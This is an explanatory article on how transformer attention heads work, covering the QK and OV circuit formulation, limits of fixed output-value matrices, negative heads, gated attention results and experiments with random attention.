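# How attention heads copy and delete information in transformers

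## What does an attention head compute?

An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. Heads are the only components that do this in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models (Nanda, 2022, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*). Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The model retrieves what it has stored about the tower at the word "Tower" but makes its prediction at the word "in", so a head has to move the information from one to the other. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test model, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

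Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network runs. Most people in that field write an attention head in a form that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic. This form is mathematically equivalent to the usual one, but it separates where a head takes information from and what it does with that information, which the usual description mixes together. According to the paper, most of the underlying mathematics was already known, and the new part was using it to analyze how models work.

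### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. A lookup table called the embedding maps each token to a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

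Layers come in pairs. First comes an attention layer, made up of heads, and then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which transforms the vector at each position separately, with a non-linear function between two linear maps. Both kinds compute something from the stream and add the result back in. In GPT-2, which also adds a learned vector for each position, the stream at position i therefore has a simple make-up at any depth:

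x_i = token embedding + position embedding + the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers at i

Whatever a layer adds to the vector stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

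The heads in one layer run in parallel without affecting each other. The original description of the transformer makes this hard to see because it joins the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into blocks, one per head. Multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives exactly the same answer. An attention layer's output is therefore a sum over heads, so one can study each head separately.

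### One head, step by step

A head reads from source positions, j, and writes to a destination position, i. It has four weight matrices, which stay fixed once training ends. In GPT-2 small, three of them map a 768-dimensional residual stream vector to 64 numbers, the head dimension. W_Q produces a query from the destination vector, while W_K and W_V produce a key and a value from each source vector. The fourth matrix, W_O, maps 64 numbers back to 768.

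The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Written out, it is

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

There is no non-linear operation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so we can multiply them into a single fixed matrix, W_QK, called the QK matrix. Multiplying W_QK by a destination vector on the left and a source vector on the right gives a single number.

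Softmax then turns the scores for one destination into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

A_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik)

The weights are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

In the last step the head averages the value vectors using these weights, and W_O maps the average back into the stream. The weights A_ij are ordinary numbers, so W_O can move inside the sum, where it meets W_V:

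W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

This is the head equation, and W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix. Softmax is the only non-linear step, so the head is a linear function of the stream when the attention weights A are held fixed, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) explain in *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the framework. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, describes the same division in terms of two axes. The attention weights mix positions, and W_OV transforms the vector at each position. The model recomputes the attention weights on every run, while W_OV and W_QK are fixed after training.

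Researchers use the term "circuit" for the whole path through these matrices, traced out to the vocabulary. The QK circuit determines where a head attends. The OV circuit runs from what the head reads to its effect on the logits. In a one-layer model, the OV circuit is the product of the unembedding, W_OV and the embedding.

Both merged matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary, is at most 64. For W_OV, this is because W_V reduces its input to 64 numbers and W_O builds its output only from those. W_QK has the same bottleneck. A head's values are therefore unaffected by at least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the stream, and everything the head writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions that is the same for every input. Wang notes that trained matrices usually have a rank of exactly 64, though the number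 of directions that have much effect is often far smaller.

The merged form is for analysis, and nobody runs a model that way. Elhage and colleagues call the idea "horribly inefficient". A full OV matrix has 589,824 entries, while its two factors together have 98,304. The merged form also removes a source of confusion, because the 64 numbers inside a head have no fixed meaning individually. Rotating the space of queries and keys together, or that of the values along with W_O, changes the factors but not the products W_QK and W_OV, so the scores and the output stay exactly the same.

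We can work through a small example by hand, in which the stream has three dimensions and the head dimension is one. The query is the third coordinate of the destination vector, the key is twice the first coordinate of the source vector, and the value is the second coordinate of the source vector. W_O writes the value into the third coordinate of the stream. The only non-zero entry in W_QK is then a 2 in row 3, column 1, and the only non-zero entry in W_OV is a 1 in row 3, column 2. For three tokens, with the third as the destination, the head computes the following.

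| Source position | Stream vector x_j | Attention score | Attention weight | W_OV x_j | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 2 | 0.79 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2.36) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.11) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0.21) |

The weights come from exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so the first is 7.39 / 9.39. (Rounding makes the three appear to add up to 1.01.) The head writes the sum of the last column, (0, 0, 2.68), and the stream at position 3 goes from (0, 2, 1) to (0, 2, 3.68). The first vector drew attention because of the 1 in its first coordinate, but the head copied only the 3 beside it from that vector. The two positions with a score of zero together contributed 0.32, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a finite score.

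### What the equation leaves out

Real models add several details. Most of them change the equation less than one might fear.

A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so the causal mask sets the score of every position after the destination i to minus infinity. Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so the sum over source positions j runs only up to i. The code also divides each score by the square root of the head dimension, which is √64 = 8 in GPT-2 small, and we can treat this constant as part of W_QK.

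Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Wang shows how to fold the subtraction and the learned factors into the weight matrices, and the constants into the biases. The division cannot be folded in because the standard deviation depends on the input. Each position has one standard deviation, so in the head equation the division rescales each source vector without changing its direction before W_OV acts. It also divides the score by one number for the destination and one for the source. The destination's number is the same for all sources, so it makes the whole set of attention weights sharper or flatter. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,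 newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

Biases are learned constants added to queries, keys and values. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) shows all three in its formulas for GPT-2, while Llama and several other recent models have none in their attention matrices. Multiplying out a score with biases b_Q and b_K gives three terms besides x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Two of these are the same for every source, so softmax cancels them. The third, b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, depends only on the source, and it gives some source vectors higher scores than others whatever the destination contains. Because the attention weights add up to one, the value bias contributes the same constant vector at every destination.

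Position matters most for W_QK. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, where W_QK acts on them as it does on anything else, so the equation still holds. Rotary position encoding, which many models use, including the Pythia family of research models, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, without adding anything to the stream. Their dot product then depends on how far apart the two positions are. In effect, a head has a separate QK matrix for every distance, W_Qᵀ R W_K, where R is the rotation for that distance. Each of these matrices has rank at most the head dimension, and the OV matrix is unaffected. Nanda notes that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX rotate only the first quarter of the dimensions.

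### Ablation, direct logit attribution and composition

Because every component adds its output to a shared sum, researchers can take a component out, or measure its share.

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output during a run and recording how much the prediction changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. The choice matters because zeros can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, and part of the change in the prediction then comes from the intervention rather than the loss of the component. Ferrando and colleagues also warn of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one and make it look less important than it was.

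Direct logit attribution measures how much an attention head contributes directly to a token's logit. A logit is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with the token's unembedding vector. The stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit splits into one term per component. A head's term splits again by source position: the contribution from source j to the logit of token w is A_ij times the dot product of W_OV x_j with the unembedding vector of w. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a single logit has no absolute scale, and researchers often compare a head's contributions to two rival tokens. The method leaves out any effect a head has on the output by changing the input of a later layer.

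Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on short sequences in which two names appear and one recurs; the task is to predict the other. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in a single layer and no MLP layer got every sequence right. Adhikari then split the residual stream at the final position into its parts. The first head's output lay mostly along the sum of the directions for the right and wrong names. The second head's output lay mostly along their difference, right minus wrong, though it also had a component along the sum. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name.

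Those two heads sit in the same layer, so neither can use the other's output. With more layers that becomes possible, and the name for it is composition. There are three kinds, according to which of the later head's inputs the earlier output enters:

- Q-composition: the earlier output enters the later head's queries and changes where that head attends from a given destination.
- K-composition: it enters the keys and changes which sources match a query. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, typically depend on this kind.
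- V-composition: it enters the values and changes what the later head moves.

Q-composition and K-composition change the later head's attention weights, but V-composition does not. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns.

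Elhage and colleagues measure from the weights how strongly two heads could compose. They multiply the earlier head's OV matrix by the matrix through which the later head reads, then divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. The later matrix is W_QK for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and W_OV for V-composition. Wang calculated that if the two heads had random orientations, the square of this score would average exactly 1/768 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Across the seven models Wang mapped, between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs scored far from chance, some above it and others below. The score measures how strongly the weights allow two heads to compose, not whether they do so on any actual text. It is also easy to miscalculate. A bug in Elhage and colleagues' code made their two-layer model appear to have less composition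 than it had, and they later published a corrected diagram.

Elhage and colleagues also used ablation to test composition in their two-layer model. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with those patterns fixed while controlling which heads' outputs entered the residual stream. This removed only the paths through V-composition and preserved the effects of Q- and K-composition. The model's predictions got only slightly worse, so they concluded that virtual attention heads mattered little in that model, though they noted that these heads may matter more in larger ones.

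## What can a head not do because its output-value matrix is fixed?

A head can act differently on different destinations only through the attention weight, a single number per source position. In the head equation, source j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j to destination i. W_OV is fixed, and x_j is the same for every destination because the model computes it only from the tokens up to j.

### Direction, sign and rank

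Suppose a head's W_OV turns the vector at the word "keep" into a vector u. Every later position that attends to "keep" through this head then receives a multiple of u from it, such as 0.8u if the attention weight is 0.8 or 0.1u if the weight is 0.1. The later position's query can change the weight but not the direction of u.

A query can change how much a head writes from a source token but not the sign, because softmax never produces a negative weight and W_OV is fixed after training. Suppose the source vector has a component along some direction v. If W_OV maps v to itself, the head adds this component at every destination that attends to the source. If W_OV maps v to −v, the head subtracts it at all of them. One head therefore cannot copy a component for one query and subtract it for another.

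This limit applies to each source separately. A head's total output can reverse between two destinations if one attends to a source that yields +v and the other to a source that yields −v. But the total is always a weighted average of what the sources yield. If two sources yield u and w, the head can write 0.7u + 0.3w but not 1.5u − 0.5w.

A head also cannot turn itself off by setting all its attention weights to zero, because it computes an average and the weights must add up to one. When it has nothing useful to add at a position, it has to attend to a source for which W_OV x_j is close to zero. In many models that source is the first token, and researchers call this concentration of attention an attention sink.

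The rank of W_OV limits how much a head can carry. A head in GPT-2 small passes 64 numbers to each destination, however many positions it reads from. If it attends to twenty tokens, those 64 numbers mix the values of all twenty. Even copying a single token is imprecise. The OV circuit gives each of roughly 50,000 tokens a list of effects on roughly 50,000 logits, and every list is a linear combination of the same 64 lists. The head can still raise the attended token's logit the most, but it can't do so without changing other tokens' logits. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models raise the probability of the token they attend to and, less strongly, of similar tokens.

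Many newer models tighten this limit by sharing W_V among several heads, a design called grouped-query attention. The heads in a group read the same directions of the residual stream and differ only in where they attend and how W_O writes the result.

### Three-token rules and their bugs

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, one can see directly what a fixed OV matrix costs. A head's effect on the prediction there involves three tokens: the source a, the destination b and a possible next token c. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the next token is "mind", with any number of words between "keep" and "in". The head's contribution to the logit of c is a product:

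f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

f₁ is the attention weight from b to a, and f₂ is the effect of a on the logit of c through the OV circuit. Neither factor depends on both b and c, so the head cannot match the next token to the destination token.

Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Suppose the head's attention to "keep" is 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and its OV circuit maps "keep" to logit contributions of +2 for "mind" and +1.5 for "bay".

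| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| keep … at | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 |

"Mind" leads in both rows. Different numbers wouldn't fix this, because if the OV circuit favoured "bay", then "bay" would lead in both rows instead. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of their models and call them bugs, though they think the trade is probably good for the model overall. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt performance, or check whether larger models have them.

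The rest of the model can hide the error. The token "at" also affects the logits directly, through its embedding and the unembedding, and this path can favour "bay" over "mind" by, say, 0.5. "Bay" then leads after "keep … at", by 1.4 to 1.2. But the direct path adds the same 0.5 after any "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier, so the presence of "keep" still pushes the model towards "at mind".

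A second head solves the problem properly. One head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.05 from "at", and its OV circuit maps "keep" to +2 for "mind" and 0 for "bay". The other attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.05 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and its OV circuit maps "keep" to 0 for "mind" and +1.5 for "bay". The sum of their outputs favors "mind" after "keep in" and "bay" after "keep at".

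| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 |
| keep … at | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 |

A model does not need a separate head for every idiom that begins with the same word, because the attention weight depends on more than two tokens. If it depended only on two tokens, each head would contribute, for a given source token, a table of products in which every row is a multiple of the same list. A table with a hundred independent rows would then take a hundred heads.

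### Positions compete for attention

An attention score depends on two positions. The weights must add up to a fixed total, so each weight depends on the scores at all positions, and a high score at one position reduces the weight on the others. Elhage and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it allows one-layer models to do things that no set of three-token rules can do.

Take a language with only four strings. The first letter is A or B, the second is C or D, the third is always Q, and the fourth depends on the first two:

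- A C Q is followed by T
- A D Q is followed by F
- B C Q is followed by F
- B D Q is followed by T

Three-token rules cannot solve this. Each rule depends only on Q and one earlier letter, so T's lead over F is the sum of a number for the first letter, a number for the second and a constant. The strings ACQ and BDQ together contain each of A, B, C and D once, and so do ADQ and BCQ, so the two pairs must have the same total lead. But a correct solution needs T to lead in both strings of one pair, which makes that pair's total positive, and F to lead in both strings of the other, which makes that pair's total negative.

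Two heads in one layer can solve this task. From Q, one head gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and A and Q a score of 0. Its OV circuit maps C to T and D to F, and maps the other letters to nothing. In ACQ, the weight on C is 0.987, so the head writes T. In BCQ, the score for C is still 5, but its weight is only 0.007 because B takes nearly all the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. This head therefore writes the right answer whenever the first letter is A, and almost nothing otherwise. The other head attends to A if A is present, and otherwise writes F for C and T for D.

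So a one-layer model is more than a list of skip-trigrams, and one cannot tell from a single score what a head will do. The rules are still a fair description of how the two heads work, as long as one remembers that they compete. Each entry in the weights shows what a rule would do if the head attended to its source, but a rule with a higher score can block one with a lower score. One therefore cannot know whether a rule applies in a given text without knowing what else the text contains.

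Even with competition, a head cannot change the direction or sign of what it writes for a given token. The head that maps C to T does so in every string, and only the amount changes.

### A head and its negative

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigram rules shared a source token but differed in destination and output. For example, if token 0 appeared earlier, token 4 followed token 1, and token 5 followed token 2. The researchers called such rules OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit's output depends on token 0 but not on which token is attending to it. When a model had fewer heads than rules, it spread each rule over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more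 features than they have neurons.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah showed that two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with no error. One head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of its completion, which is token 4 for token 1 and token 5 for token 2. The other head attends to token 0 if it is present and otherwise to the current token. It writes nothing when it attends to token 0, and the exact negative of the first head's output when it attends to the current token. The model therefore predicts the completion if token 0 came earlier. Otherwise the two heads cancel and the model treats all next tokens as equally likely.

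The pair is a copying head and a negative copying head only in a loose sense, because one head copies and the other cancels the completion of the current token rather than the token itself. The pair gets around the limit on direction because both heads can attend to their own position. The source and destination are then the same token, so what the OV matrix writes depends on the attending token. The effect is conditional because other positions compete for each head's attention in the softmax.

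Trained models were less tidy, with each of the two heads handling a subset of the rules. The researchers said they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, because they had mistaken a simple algorithm for too many rules squeezed into too few heads.

The same trick gets around the limit on sign. If one head writes +v and another writes −v from the same source, their total contribution is v multiplied by the first head's attention weight minus the second's. Both weights are positive, but their difference can have either sign, and queries control both weights. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.8v, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 subtract 0.8v. Trained models contain negative heads, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered.

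### Negative attention weights

If two heads can do what one cannot, the limit on sign may matter very little in a large model. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) argues that negative attention weights add little to ordinary transformers, because their value and output matrices can already subtract. The paper studies Backpack models, which lack this alternative. A Backpack model gives each word several fixed vectors, one for each sense, and uses the context only to decide how much of each to add. With only positive weights, it can represent a word as mostly about finance and partly about rivers, but it needs a negative weight to represent "finance, and not river". Even in a Backpack model, the restriction is strict only with a single head, because several heads can partly cancel one another.

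Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, see more to gain. They point out that a softmax head relies on its static OV matrix to determine whether it copies or deletes what it attends to, and they propose to let the query and key determine this instead. Their mechanism, Cog Attention, applies softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores the signs:

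A_ij = sign(score_ij) · exp|score_ij| / Σ_k exp|score_ik|

A score of −3 thus gets a weight of the same size as a score of +3, but negative. A single head can therefore copy from one source and delete what it reads from another, and its OV matrix no longer has to encode the choice. *Integral Transformer* (2025) compares this formula with that of the Differential Transformer, which computes two softmax patterns and subtracts a learned multiple of one from the other, so its weights can also be negative.

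Both designs change only the multiple. Every source vector still ends up somewhere on one line through zero, whatever the destination.

### A gate at the destination

Another remedy makes the matrix itself depend on the destination. The head averages its value vectors as usual. Before W_O acts, the model multiplies each entry of the average by a number between zero and one, called a gate. It computes the gates from the destination vector with a further learned matrix, W_g, and a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from zero to one: g(x_i) = σ(W_g x_i). The head then writes

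W_O diag(g(x_i)) Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij [W_O diag(g(x_i)) W_V] x_j

where diag(g) is a matrix with the gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression in square brackets takes the place of W_OV. It is different for every destination, which makes it a matrix that the model computes from its input, an idea that goes back to work on fast weights. As *HyperMLP* (2026) points out, such a gate changes what the head reads out and leaves the addressing, the part that determines where it attends, as it was.

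Even if its gates are always positive, a head with two channels can copy a component to some destinations and delete it at others. Suppose both channels read the source's component along v, and W_O writes the first channel as +v and the second as −v. Without gates, the channels cancel and the head does nothing. With gates g₁ and g₂ that depend on the destination, the head copies the component multiplied by g₁ − g₂. A destination with gates of 0.95 and 0.05 receives 0.9 of the component (times the attention weight). Swapping the gates changes 0.9 to −0.9, so the head deletes most of the component if the stream at that destination already contains it.

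Gates also fix the "keep" bug with a single head. One channel can carry the effect on "mind" and the other the effect on "bay", with "in" opening the first and "at" the second, using the same gates of 0.95 and 0.05. After "keep … in", the head then adds 1.52 to "mind" and 0.06 to "bay". After "keep … at", it adds 0.06 to "mind" and about 0.86 to "bay". The gates connect b with c, which the product f₁ · f₂ could not do.

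For any single destination, the matrix in brackets still has a rank of at most the head dimension. Everything the head writes still lies in the subspace that W_O can reach, and the gates only select within that subspace.

The algebra shows that a gated head can switch between copying and deleting, but not that training produces such heads or that they would make a model better.

### What gates do in trained models

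In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested more than 30 variants of gated attention. They trained the models in the main comparison on 400 billion tokens. Each of these models has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.54 billion of them for each token. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better), scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and the average share of attention on the first token.

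| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Destination gate, one per dimension | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| Destination gate, one per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Source gate, one per dimension | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |
| Destination gate, confined to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |
| Constant gate, same for every input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |

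Extra parameters do not explain the gain. The best variant adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for 16 more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate's position also matters. Perplexity stayed between 5.98 and 6.02 when the gate was applied to the queries, to the keys or after W_O.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a non-linear step between W_V and W_O makes the low-rank map they form more expressive. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) supports this by proving that gated attention needs fewer samples to learn, and by giving a theoretical reason why gates help with the rank limit when they are applied to the values or to their average but not when they are applied elsewhere. The second explanation is that the gates are mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116 in the best variant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the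 gates filter out context irrelevant to the current query.

The results from their variants favour the second explanation. One gate per head multiplies everything the head writes by a single positive number, so it cannot change the direction or sign, and it would have the same effect before or after W_O. Yet it achieved 88 percent of the best variant's reduction in perplexity. Gates confined to the range from 0.5 to 1 achieved 48 percent of that reduction. They cannot shut a head off, but they can change direction and sign, because the difference between two of them can be positive or negative.

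Constant gates achieved 41 percent, which is odd, because multiplying them into W_O after training gives an ordinary head with a fixed OV matrix. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these gates more likely helped by changing how training went than by adding non-linearity, which is how Qiu and colleagues explain this gain too. The variants differ less clearly on MMLU, where one gate per head ties with the confined gates. On perplexity, at least, a head's ability to write nothing seems to matter more than its ability to choose between copying and deleting.

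The attention sinks fit this reading. A head that can close its gates does not need to attend to the first token, and the share of attention there fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. With a gate at the source, it fell only to 29.7 percent. A source gate makes the value a non-linear function of the source vector, but the gate's value is the same for every destination, so it cannot turn the head off for one query and leave it on for another.

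In a model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with the MLP layers narrowed to keep the number of parameters equal, adding gates improved perplexity modestly, from 6.180 to 6.130. Some of the other benefits were larger. In a larger, 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, training at a high learning rate failed without gates. The gated model trained normally at that rate and ended up better than it did at a lower one. Qiu and colleagues also took models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended their position encoding to cover 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, and the ungated one scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. The gates added less than 2 percent to the running time.

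NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its best paper awards, and the committee expected the idea to be widely adopted. Several developers have since used it. According to Raschka in *gated attention*, 12 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-Next use gated attention, as do 15 of the 60 in the largest Qwen3.5 variant he describes. The other layers in both models use a recurrent mechanism instead of softmax attention. Arcee's Trinity Large has gates in all 60 of its layers. Kimi Linear combines gated attention layers with recurrent ones in a pattern similar to Qwen's (Raschka, *hybrid attention*).

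The developers' reasons for adding gates have little to do with copying and deleting. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists fewer attention sinks, smaller extreme activations, better evaluation results and better generalisation to long sequences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes extreme activations after the output matrix that other measures had not eliminated. Beam's developers chose one gate per dimension because one gate per head had been less effective in preliminary experiments, either against gradient spikes or for long contexts. This is some evidence that per-dimension gates do more than switch heads off. Beam's developers also set the gates' initial bias to −2.5, so that each gate starts at about 0.08 and the attention layers contribute little at first.

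*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the experiments stop at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, but that developers now deploy models with longer contexts and different architectures. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that adding gates to a trained model requires retraining it, and that researchers have a poor understanding of how gate values develop during training.

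Gates make a head harder to interpret because the product W_O W_V no longer fully determines what the head does with a given source vector. To treat the head as a linear function of the residual stream, researchers have to record the gates at each destination along with the attention weights, and hold both fixed. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models have no such gates, so researchers can still work out what each of their heads would write for a given source vector from the weights alone.

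## In what sense is the query-key product a dynamic computation?

W_QK and W_OV are both fixed, but the attention weights differ from one text to the next because W_QK multiplies two vectors that both come from the text.

### Activation times activation

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network multiplies a trained weight by an activation, a number the network computes from its input. In a linear layer, y = Wx, for example, only x depends on the input, so doubling x doubles y. An attention score, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, contains two activation vectors, so doubling both multiplies the score by four.

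We can also write the score as (W_QKᵀ x_i)ᵀ x_j. For a given destination i, this is a linear layer that turns the source vector x_j into one number. Its weights are the entries of W_QKᵀ x_i, which the model computes during the same forward pass.

In the three-token example from the first section, the score is twice the destination's third coordinate times the source's first coordinate. If we change only the destination's third coordinate, the same head behaves as follows:

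| Destination's third coordinate | Score of token 1 | Attention weight on token 1 | Amount the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.06 | 1.60 |

W_QK and W_OV are the same in every row, and so are the three values that the head averages.

The query-key product is dynamic in the sense that the model uses it to build a new matrix A for every text, and A mixes positions. Depending on the input is not enough, since every activation in the network does that. Other parts of some models also multiply activations together, but those products stay within one position. For example, the MLP layers in Llama multiply two functions of the same stream vector, entry by entry, and the gates in gated attention work in a similar way.

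The query-key product can be dynamic without a learned query matrix. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, trained small GPT-style models with W_Q set to the identity matrix, so that each head uses its own slice of the normalised stream vector as its query. After they adjusted the constant that scales the scores, a 117-million-parameter model of this kind matched a standard model with 124 million. Standard models cut down to the same size did worse. Each score is still a product of two activation vectors, but W_K is the only learned matrix that determines how they are combined. Karbevski and Mijoski have not tested larger models or repeated the runs with different random seeds.

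### Holding the attention pattern constant

Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns to test composition, and the same method can also isolate the dynamic part in a thought experiment. If the model has no MLP layers and we ignore layer normalisation, the logits in the second run, which uses the saved patterns, are a linear function of the tokens.

This follows from the head equation. Write t_j for the token at position j, as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Let W_E be the embedding and W_U the unembedding. In a one-layer model, leaving out position vectors, the logits at position i are

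W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads. Once the numbers A^h_ij are constants, every token vector appears only once in each term, multiplied by fixed matrices. More layers don't change this, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

Linearity here means that tokens cannot affect each other's contributions. If we swap one token for another in the second run, the logits change by the same amount regardless of the rest of the text. In a normal run, one token can change what another contributes only by changing the attention weights.

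The four-string language from the previous section needs an attention pattern that changes with the input. If the pattern were frozen across all four strings, a one-layer model could do no better than the three-token rules that fail on that language.

The linear function from the experiment depends on the text that supplied the attention patterns, since different texts produce different patterns. An attention-only model is therefore a very large family of linear functions, and the query-key products determine which one applies. Freezing the patterns doesn't make a model with MLP layers linear, but it does fix the proportions in which information moves between positions.

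### What a model can learn with random attention

Freezing a trained model's attention patterns shows how its computation divides up, but not how much the model needs dynamic attention. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by training models in which parts of attention stay random throughout. They compared the standard Llama architecture with variants of it, two of which are relevant here.

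Frozen-QK leaves W_Q and W_K at their random starting values and trains everything else. Its attention is still dynamic, because the attention weights are computed from products of activations and so change with the text. MixiT (short for "mixing transformer") has static attention. It has no queries or keys, and each attention layer mixes positions with a random matrix that is the same for every text. The value matrices, MLP layers and embeddings train as usual.

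| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Language modelling, Wikitext (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Language modelling, Fineweb-edu (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
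| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must produce the matching value. ("Key" and "value" here are tokens in the text, not the vectors inside a head.) In the k-hop task, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, move to the token that followed it, and do this k times in total. In the string "adcada", two hops from the final "a" lead first to "d" and then to "c".

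MixiT fails at retrieval, with an accuracy of 11 percent. Picking a value from the sequence at random would be right about 13 percent of the time, since the number of pairs varied evenly from one to 30. MixiT can do the addition tasks because the digits or numbers to combine are always in the same positions, so a fixed mixture can bring them together and the MLP layers can do the arithmetic. It can also classify the sentiment of reviews, which Dong and colleagues suggest depends mostly on a review's words taken together. In retrieval, the position of the answer depends on the text's content, and a matrix drawn before the model receives the text cannot adapt to that.

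MixiT's accuracy rose with the number of heads on ten-digit addition and on brackets, but not on sentiment. Each head has its own random matrix, so adding heads gives the MLP layers more mixtures to process.

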